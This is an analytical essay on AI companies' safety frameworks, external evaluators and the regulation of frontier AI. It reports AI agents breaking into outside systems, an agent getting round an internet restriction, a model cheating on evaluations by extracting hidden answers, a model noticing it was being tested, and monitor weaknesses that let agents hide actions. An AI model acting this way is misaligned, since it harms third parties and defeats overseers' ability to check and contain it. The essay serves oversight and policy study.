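| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 1st |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2nd |
| Google | 77% | 20% | 3rd |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 4th |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
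| xAI | Not a signatory | 16% | 7th |

Companies do much better in the first column than in the second because the White House asked for fairly little and Stelling and colleagues ask for a lot. The companies rank in a similar order throughout, which suggests that the studies reflect some real difference between them, though it may partly be a difference in how much each company publishes. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the index doesn't certify how safely a model performs in use.

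All three studies rely mostly on what companies disclose, and none sent anyone inside a company to check. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) observes that outsiders often can't tell whether developers follow their frameworks. Outsiders can tell, however, when a company doesn't publish something it promised to. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which had promised to share the results of its safety tests but released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. xAI had also put specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework. Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published the following month, left the thresholds out.

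### How the frameworks have changed

Companies that keep to their current framework may still be promising less than they used to. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared each commitment across successive versions of seven companies' frameworks. He then checked whether a reader could have learned of each change from the company's own account of the revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post.

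Suppose the developer in the example raises its limit from two break-ins to six. If it states the new limit, the change counts as announced. If it writes only that it has "updated its cyber thresholds", the change is partly announced, and if it doesn't mention the change at all, the change is silent. Zhu found 392 significant changes in revisions for which the company had given some account, of which 118 were silent and 134 partly announced. Readers would therefore have missed 30 per cent of the changes if partly announced changes count as disclosed, and 64 per cent if they don't. By the second measure, readers would have missed 70 per cent of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52 per cent of those that strengthened one.

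| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| OpenAI, first version to second | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

Zhu reports that 75 per cent of changes to existing commitments weakened them. That figure excludes new commitments, which companies added in large numbers. If we include them, about 48 per cent of all changes made a framework weaker. Neither figure is weighted by importance, so dropping a promise to stop training counts the same as dropping a promise to keep a list.

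The coding also needs an independent check, because no one besides Zhu has coded the documents. He used Anthropic's Claude models to help grade the policies of Anthropic and its rivals. Other Claude models repeated part of the work and got similar totals, but they often disagreed with him on whether a change was announced or only partly announced. Still, the results are unfavorable to Anthropic, which usually publishes a marked-up copy showing every edit but didn't do so for version 3.0, its largest revision.

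The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the other developer. The first version committed OpenAI to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. The second, as Zhu points out, leaves outside testing to OpenAI's discretion, and OpenAI did not include this change among the twelve it listed.

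Google DeepMind made one of its thresholds vaguer. It had promised extra safeguards for a model that could speed up AI research substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rate of progress in 2020–2024. An auditor could have tested a model against that figure. The later version refers only to a substantial speed-up from "historical rates", although the company said it had "sharpened" its definitions. But the company has also extended its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and models it uses internally, and its most recent revision strengthened more commitments than it weakened.

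### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first developer to publish a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the strong wording, calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

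That commitment is missing from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. Williams and Freund compare the two versions in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research institute GovAI. They note that some of the most demanding safeguards are now recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will "strive to advance". The company has also published safety goals for itself, but wrote, "Rather than being hard commitments, these are public goals" (Anthropic, 2026). It kept its existing protections, including filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It also promised new reports every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including those used only inside the company if they pose significant extra risk.

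Anthropic gave several reasons. It said that if it stopped while others carried on, less careful developers would take the lead. Tests were also less conclusive than it had expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Longer laboratory studies finish only after more powerful models are available. Anthropic also said that no single company could provide some of the safeguards, such as protecting its files against the most capable foreign intelligence services. In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

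The argument about competitors was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge. Anthropic says it had hoped other companies and governments would adopt similar rules before the required safeguards became very expensive. Its point about inconclusive tests is stronger, though it also applies to any law based on capability thresholds, including the one Amodei now wants. Another problem, according to Williams and Freund, is that a company required to pause when its model crosses a threshold has a reason not to notice the crossing.

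Whether Anthropic broke its promise depends on what people think it promised. The 2023 version of its policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". From the second version, in October 2024, it could also do so if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic changed the policy openly, before it had to pause because of any model, so in the terms used here it revised its promise. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was responsible for how easy it had been to get the impression that the company was binding itself. One commenter under his post wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that it was. According to Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, many outsiders who follow the company closely believe that it broke its commitments.

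Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to approve of it, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They prefer an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow. That is a reasonable way to judge the new policy, but it also means the old pledge gave the public very little protection, even though lawmakers in California, New York and Europe had drawn on such frameworks when writing their rules.

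Another change in version 3.0 may soon matter more. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic, the company had to argue that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 has only a higher threshold, for a model that could compress two years of past AI progress into one. METR estimated this autumn that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before. That is uncomfortably close to the new threshold, but the two figures use different baselines, so the estimate doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed it. If a model did cross it, version 3.0 would require Anthropic to pursue its published safety goals, but not to stop.

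Anthropic has kept changing its policy, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. In November Anthropic delayed a training run by six weeks, although its policy no longer implied that it would pause. A company's written commitments are therefore not always a good guide to how cautious it will be.

### OpenAI's pauses and the model it held back

OpenAI's decisions in August and September are the best evidence that a developer will make real sacrifices for safety when no law requires it. In July it found that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks) that prepared its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. For a developer that releases a new model every four months, two weeks is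 about a ninth of the time between releases.

In late September OpenAI went further and stopped training and testing its most capable models. It also stopped running them with access to tools. News reports give different reasons for the decision. The Press Trust of India, summarising a report by OpenAI, traced it to an agent that got round a restriction on internet access on 20 September. The Associated Press linked the decision to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident it had added enough safeguards, so the company itself would judge whether they were enough.

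On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Outsiders could confirm only some of this. Customers can see that a company hasn't released a product, but they can't see the test results that led to the decision or rule out a commercial reason. A pause in training is much harder to verify. METR and Redwood Research published independent reports on the Hugging Face attack, but they covered what the agents had done, not whether OpenAI had stopped training. The public mostly has to rely on OpenAI's own account of how long and how extensive the pauses were.

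Dismissing the decisions for that reason would be unfair, since OpenAI was giving up sales and time in a close race. But both pauses came after things had gone wrong, and a safety framework is supposed to make a company stop before that happens.

### Test agents that reached outside systems

In several incidents this year, AI agents that companies were training or testing reached computer systems that belonged to other people. The companies' own announcements and press reports give these dates:

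| Incident | Who made it public | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face, on 16 July | OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July and published a full report on 26 August |
| Anthropic's models enter the systems of three organisations, from April | Anthropic, on 30 July | At least three months after the first break-in |
| OpenAI's agent gets round a restriction on internet access, 20 September | OpenAI, by 25 September | Five days at most |

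The victim of the July attack made it public four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. About 700 agents took part, so this was not a small event to miss. Anthropic disclosed its three cases itself, and a fourth in September. The long gap could mean that it was slow to tell people or slow to notice, and neither is reassuring. OpenAI was much quicker in September, when it was already under close scrutiny.

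California requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. For the Hugging Face attack, the deadline would have been about 4 August if the 15 days began when OpenAI identified its agents. But the law covers a loss of control over a model mainly when someone is killed or injured, so the deadline may not have applied. The reports are also confidential, so the public wouldn't necessarily know if OpenAI had filed one.

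The companies' frameworks did not fit these incidents well because they focused mostly on what a model could do and which safeguards it needed before release. These failures happened during training and testing, where the question was whether the company had properly contained the model. OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development only for models at its highest danger level. The Future of Life Institute, whose evidence ended a month before the attack, had already advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using models internally before using them widely. In August OpenAI said it would rewrite its rules.

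Anthropic removed references to cyber operations from its main policy in February, about two months before the first of its break-ins. Earlier versions listed them only as something to keep assessing. The company covers cyberattacks in its separate framework for California's law. But Anthropic says faulty test set-ups caused the break-ins, and a threshold for dangerous capabilities doesn't stop anyone from connecting a test to the internet by mistake.

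None of this clearly broke a published promise. In Seoul the companies had committed to assessing risks before and during training "as appropriate", and a company can argue that almost any amount of checking was appropriate.

### Boards, trusts and foundations

Some developers have tried to give someone other than the chief executive the power to stop them. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and since October 2025 a non-profit called the OpenAI Foundation has controlled the commercial company. The foundation appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt a release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured safety commitments before allowing the reorganisation. However, nearly everyone on the foundation's board also sat on the company's board when the arrangement began. Within the company, a Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's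 leaders can overrule the group, and the Future of Life Institute wants the company to end that power.

OpenAI's board had the legal right to remove its chief executive, but when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, it could not keep him out. Most of the staff threatened to leave, investors objected, and he was back within five days. Roberto Tallarita, a legal scholar writing on the site ProMarket, attributes the dismissal to concerns about safety, although the board said publicly that Altman had not been consistently candid with it.

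Tallarita argues more generally that even a board protected from investors needs someone to make it stick to its mission. Usually only state attorneys general can enforce the duties of a non-profit's directors, and he thinks they are too busy to do it well. (He wrote this before two of them intervened in OpenAI's reorganisation.) No contract can specify in advance when a board should give up revenue for safety. He would therefore give outsiders the legal power and a financial reason to hold the company to its mission, though he admits that such a scheme may be impossible to design.

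Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the right to appoint a majority of the company's directors, and its trustees, by design, own no shares. A large enough majority of shareholders can change this arrangement without the trustees' consent. If Anthropic goes ahead with a model partly because competitors' models are just as risky, both the board and the trust must approve the report that explains why. According to Anthropic's list of policy changes, since April the trust has also been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. But the old policy let the board make changes after consulting the trust, so the trust could not veto the decision to drop the pledge to pause.

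Other developers have weaker arrangements. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to an ethics board to oversee the most advanced work. Twelve years later, the Future of Life Institute still can't tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release against its executives' wishes. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in any detail, and that seven of twelve frameworks included no role for internal audit.

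The Accord requires board committees, but a committee at Meta would be overseeing Zuckerberg, who controls most of the shareholders' votes and can replace the directors who sit on it. The committee could still put an awkward finding on record, which would be useful if a court or regulator later asked for it.

### Employees who report concerns

Employees often know about a problem long before outsiders do. VandeHei and Allen report that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. The public learned this from the press rather than from either company's safety reports. Amodei later confirmed part of the reporting.

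Companies have sometimes discouraged staff from criticising them. Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the condition after the news site Vox reported it, and said it had never taken anyone's shares. The Future of Life Institute gives Meta reasonable marks for its written whistleblower policy but criticises it for enforcing a similar agreement.

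Anthropic has an anonymous channel through which staff can report possible violations of its policy. It also shows ordinary employees its risk reports without the redactions in the public version, so hundreds of people could notice if the public version were misleading. The channel can alert managers to problems they don't know about, but because reports go to the company itself, it is much less use if managers already know and have decided to carry on.

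California's SB 53 protects some employees who report concerns to the authorities, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections cover staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so they may not cover an engineer who sees a test agent reach someone else's network. The state's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law, and a large developer now breaks the law if it violates its own framework. The general law should therefore protect an engineer who reports that a model exceeded a published limit on break-ins. If the developer promises only "appropriate" safeguards in its framework, the engineer will struggle to show a violation and takes a much greater risk by speaking up.

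## Whether outsiders can know enough to set and check the rules

An engineer who reports a faulty filter needs someone outside the company who can understand the report. Opponents of public control doubt that governments have enough such people. They argue that if only the developers understand their models, an independent regulator will know too little and will write worse rules than the companies would.

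This argument treats as one the three kinds of knowledge that someone needs to set a limit on break-ins: how the developer built the model, what the model can do, and how much harm a break-in would cause. Developers know far more than outsiders about how they built their models, because they chose the data and the training methods and keep most of the details secret.

Companies have less of a lead over outsiders in knowing what a model can do. A model can learn to break into networks during training without anyone programming it to, so the developer has to test it to find out, just as an outsider would. The developer can start earlier and run more tests, but a test becomes less useful once models score too well for it to show their limits. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's report, notes that this has happened to Anthropic's best task-based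 tests of automated research. Governments also know things that companies don't. Sexton wants reviewers to consult intelligence agencies because classified information could affect whether a model is safe to release. An agency might know, for example, that a foreign group is already trying to get into hospital networks.

Developers have no advantage over outsiders in judging the harm AI could do. For example, a hospital's managers know how many days they can treat patients with paper records, which neither developers nor specialist evaluators know. METR, a non-profit evaluator, acknowledges in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it lacks expertise in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons, so it did not examine Anthropic's assumptions about those fields in depth. A regulator would therefore need several kinds of outsider.

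### From the public product to the inside of the company

What an outsider can learn depends on the access the company gives. For example, an evaluator would need enough access to check whether the company's filter stops 98% of break-in attempts.

| Access | What the evaluator can use | What it can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | The model as customers get it | How often break-ins succeed with the filter on |
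| Early access without safeguards | An unreleased model with the filter off, often with its written reasoning | How much harm the model could do if someone got round the filter |
| Internals and training records | The model's files, earlier versions and training data | Whether the developer trained the model on the test |
| Access close to an employee's | Internal tools, records and staff | Whether the developer left out bad results or ignored its own limit |

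When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had early access to a version without safeguards and could read the model's reasoning. It tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for instance by extracting hidden answers. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR (2026) considered none of these figures reliable.

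METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed the misbehaviour and told METR about it, but warned that later models that seem better behaved may only have learned to avoid detection. Ruling this out takes deep access to the company's internal systems, so a short test before release can't do it. In February, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to its *Scheming research*. The reason, according to Anthropic's own documentation, was that the model often remarked that it was being tested, so good behaviour in the tests revealed little about how it would behave elsewhere.

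Outsiders need no permission to test models that anyone can download. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR lists its 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen as having had "no company involvement". The leading American models are mostly closed, so their developers decide who gets more access than the public product allows.

### What outsiders have found

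Outsiders given access have found problems that developers missed. In July 2025 specialists from CAISI, the federal testing centre, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on a customer's behalf. They had early access to learn how it worked, and later attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that they found two new security flaws, which a skilled attacker could have used to take over a user's session. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless, but then found a way past those protections that worked about half the time. In the same account, OpenAI credits the UK's AI Security Institute with helping to strengthen its safeguards against biological misuse.

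OpenAI published this account to promote its work with the two governments, so it probably picked examples that made everyone look good. But a company has no reason to invent security flaws in its own product, and the finding shows that a public body can have expertise that a leading developer lacks.

Two outside researchers were enough to find several new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into the company from 21 July to 11 August this year, and the two could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. One of the weaknesses could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards,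 but the evaluators had not checked the fixes. In March, a single METR employee finished a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic and also found new weaknesses, according to METR's list of its work.

Outsiders can also check a company's reasoning. In February Anthropic reported a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its tests had become too easy to measure the model's ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The most important question asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. An employee who thought the chance was 40 per cent had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 1 per cent.

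Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR reviewed Anthropic's evidence from 6 March to 27 April, with access to the survey questions and other unpublished material. It learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and it criticised Anthropic for following up only with the employees whose answers implied more risk. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's evidence would not have been enough, but still agreed that the risk was very low because of other evidence, such as METR's own tests and the months in which customers had used the model without any credible report of such automation.

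That kind of finding is useful to a regulator because, although the company was probably right, its argument was poor, and a company that reasons this way about a more capable model could be wrong. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's next risk report in October and again questioned the method while agreeing that the risk was low.

METR's 11-week study of the pace of progress at Anthropic also covered unreleased models, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump.

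In August Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026)). METR's later estimate uses a different baseline, so it doesn't contradict this. But Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the study, took the estimate to mean that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. Anthropic promised its own analysis within weeks. Outsiders had measured the pace, but Anthropic still decided whether that meant it had crossed its threshold.

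### Budgets, staff and pay

CAISI has a budget of $15 million a year, which Sexton considers too small to assess models systematically. He wants at least $100 million. METR, a private non-profit, secured commitments of about $71 million in six months this year, nearly five times CAISI's annual budget.

The UK institute had roughly £66 million a year in 2025 and more than 100 technical staff. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff, though only some of them worked on the safety of the most capable models, and it planned to spend about €9 million on contractors to help with testing. By comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024 on computing power for research and development alone. CAISI's annual budget would have covered a little over a day of that spending.

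Pay differs almost as much. US federal salaries generally stop just below $200,000, and the UK institute has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received an average of $1.5 million each in shares.

These comparisons make the public bodies look weaker than they are, because checking a model costs far less than building one. Suppose five developers each release three models a year, and a team of ten needs six weeks to test each model for one hazard. The 15 reviews would take 900 person-weeks, or about 20 people working 45 weeks a year. Testing for five hazards would take 100 people. At $300,000 each, including overheads but not computing power, they would cost $30 million a year. CAISI can't afford that, but the budget Sexton proposes would easily cover it, and a single developer could pay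 for it without much difficulty.

### How the embedded evaluators work

On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR researchers access close to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that they received company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's risk teams. Staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, confidential legal advice and details of how the models are built.

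Anthropic says an evaluator needs expertise, independence, freedom to publish and enough access. It sorts its outside evaluators into three levels, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). At the lowest level, groups such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Groups at the middle level get more information and don't need approval. METR is the only group at the top level so far. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

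OpenAI signed its own agreements on 16 November with four organisations. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will publish some of what it learns. OpenAI says the arrangement supports its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

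| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluators | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays | METR's donors | METR's donors for METR; OpenAI's policy is to offer assessors payment that doesn't depend on the result |
| What they can see | Most of what Anthropic's risk staff see | Material for an agreed set of questions |
| How long they stay | Amodei pledged "ongoing" access | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
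| What they may publish | Their own findings, minus information in set categories | For Apollo, its own conclusions, but OpenAI can remove evidence behind them |
| Whether they can stop a model | No | No |

METR accepts no payment from companies, but they give it access to their models and let it use them for free, including for its own research (Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). A company could withdraw both from an evaluator it disliked. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. An evaluator that might one day accept such an offer has a large conflict of interest, even if it never does.

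The terms of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI affect what it can learn and publish. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to hide data merely because they are unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if it verifies it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

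In September Altman promised evaluators the kind of access employees have. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, welcomes the new agreements as a start but says they fall well short of that promise, and objects that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Transluce hopes to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results when it decides on a release, which would fill part of that gap. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said the terms would make it easy for the company to hide what it wanted. They may have a grievance, but they also know from working there what an employee can see.

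Both companies have given outside evaluators better terms during the year. In the spring Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its risk report, and in June OpenAI could legally block METR's conclusions if they relied on unpublished information. METR warned in June that the public shouldn't treat its evaluation as "robust formal oversight". The researchers who tested OpenAI's monitoring in the summer couldn't independently disclose what the company had removed from their report, but Apollo can now explain how such removals affect its conclusions. But both companies made these changes voluntarily and could reverse them when an agreement ends. Amodei's proposed law would prevent that by making evaluators compulsory.

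Critics also doubt that small teams can keep up. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He noted that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, and he expects six people to spend most of their time reading. Whether he is right depends on what they are looking for. By checking a sample of records, six people can catch a repeated failure, but they would probably miss a single serious mistake. Suppose they check a random 5 per cent of the company's incident records. If staff have wrongly labelled 60 serious incidents as harmless, the team has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If there is only one such incident, the team has a 95 per cent chance of missing it.

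### What compulsory disclosure can and can't bring out

A law could make companies hand over what they know, as California's SB 53 partly does. That helps with biased advice, because a company can't gain much by describing its test records favourably if it must also give them to an inspector. A government can then use the company's knowledge without trusting its judgement.

A company can still choose which tests to report. Suppose its model breaks in on 5 per cent of attempts on average, while the rule allows no more than two successes in a hundred. The model will still pass a single test of 100 attempts by luck about 12 per cent of the time. If the company runs the test ten times and reports only the best result, the chance of a pass rises to about 72 per cent, even though every number in the report is true. A rule that made companies register each test in advance and report every result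 would close this gap, and an embedded evaluator could check that they complied.

Untested hazards are harder to deal with. A company that never measured how well its model can attack power stations has no results to disclose, and a weak disclosure law may reward it for not testing. Anthropic's August risk report left cyberattacks out of its main categories of catastrophic risk. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi found this omission odd given the year's events. Anthropic's trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the company's report. A public body can reduce the problem by listing the hazards that every developer must test for, which it can do without knowing how the developers built their models.

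Companies also can't disclose a failure they haven't noticed. According to the same August report, Anthropic overlooked a gap in one of its filters for eleven months. A reporting deadline wouldn't have exposed the gap sooner, but an outsider testing the filter might have.

Courts can obtain some of the remaining information because they can order a company to produce documents, a power that an evaluator working there by invitation lacks. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported. OpenAI may dispute the number, and a lawsuit is a slow way to check it.

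### Secrets, security and changing sides

Companies can reasonably object to telling outsiders everything. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote of METR's November report, "We redacted a lot", and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

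The second reason is a good one for keeping the details from the public, but not from a regulator. METR had already seen the data, and a public agency could see them under the same duty of confidentiality. The public would then have to trust the agency's conclusion without seeing all the evidence, but that is better than having to trust the company's. Companies also fear that evaluators will pass secrets to rivals, and METR works with several companies. In the summer, OpenAI responded to this concern by escorting the two researchers on site and making them use company devices that never left the premises.

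Outsiders can create security risks too. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had gone beyond the intended limits of cyberattack tests run by two outside partners. METR has had two security incidents this year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, though METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. These incidents are a good reason to inspect evaluators' security before giving them a dangerous model. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's own tests also went wrong this year, so the incidents don't show that companies should do all the testing.

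The last worry is that regulators and companies employ the same people. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the institute that became CAISI, joined Anthropic in 2025, and Paul Christiano, who led the institute's safety work, had earlier worked at OpenAI. Disclosures in the report by Ziosi and colleagues on California's law show that members of the report's writing group went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Another member now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, and another works at Transluce, one of OpenAI's assessors.

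Regulators benefit in part from hiring former AI company employees, who know how models are built, which is the knowledge outsiders most lack. Public bodies can also recruit from elsewhere. In October 2025 the UK institute appointed an interim director, Adam Beaumont, who had been head of AI at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency (Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*).

Moves from government to developers are more dangerous, because an official who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to be lenient with it. A government could make officials wait a year before joining a company they had tested. If the year were unpaid, few experts would take the public job, because they could earn so much at a developer. The government could instead keep paying their salaries during the wait, which at federal rates would cost less than $2 million a year for ten departing officials.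 An official willing to wait would still have a reason to be lenient, so the agency would also need a second team to repeat some of the tests.

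## What happened when other industries wrote or checked their own safety rules

Governments have let chemical companies, banks, aircraft makers and nuclear plants write or check some of their own safety rules. In several of these industries, researchers could later compare what companies reported with what happened. Because people tend to investigate failures, we can't use these cases to estimate how often self-regulation works, but we can get some idea of what its success depends on.

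### Chemical companies set their own targets

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans blamed the whole chemical industry, and the share who viewed it favourably fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association launched Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that every member had to adopt. According to the researcher Jennifer Nash, trade associations have imposed such codes only in industries that the public distrusts.

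Responsible Care listed more than 100 management practices but let each company choose its own targets. The pollution code set a goal of "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but no amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies graded their own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the grades. The association had never expelled a member for falling short, partly because competition law limits how far rivals can punish each other.

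King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked, using the reports of toxic chemical releases that federal law requires from factories. They followed 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996 and weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. Then they compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected from a plant of its size making the same kind of product.

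Members were dirtier than similar non-members when the programme began, and afterwards they improved more slowly. The slower improvement is less certain, because the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox looked only at how companies changed after joining or leaving. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would make them look worse. It is safer to conclude only that there was no sign of the programme making its members cleaner.

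After 1990, non-members began improving faster, while members improved no faster than before. A trade association could still have pointed to impressive progress, because the industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a "smoke screen", because a careless company could join and look like a careful one.

The industry did later change the programme. Responding to the research, it said it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King has since written that a federal report credited the study with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise (Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*). He is not a neutral judge of his own influence, but the industry did adopt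 the kind of check he had said was missing.

### Banks measured their own risk

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. Banks usually want to hold less of it than regulators want them to. Basel II, a set of international rules that Germany adopted in 2007, let large banks use their own statistical models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. Lower estimates reduced the amount of capital a bank had to hold.

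This was much stricter than Responsible Care. Supervisors had to approve every model, and a bank first had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied the 45 German banks that chose this approach. Supervisors approved the models one at a time, so a bank's estimates for some loans affected its capital requirement while its estimates for other loans didn't yet.

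Suppose two of these banks lend to the same furniture maker. Both estimate the chance that it will default within a year, but only the first bank's estimate affects how much capital that bank must hold. If the second bank put the chance at 1 per cent, the first would typically put it between 0.71 and 0.78 per cent. Across the whole sample, the estimates used to set capital requirements were too low in every year from 2008 to 2012, through both a slump and a recovery in the German economy. If regulators had used actual default rates, these banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76 per cent more.

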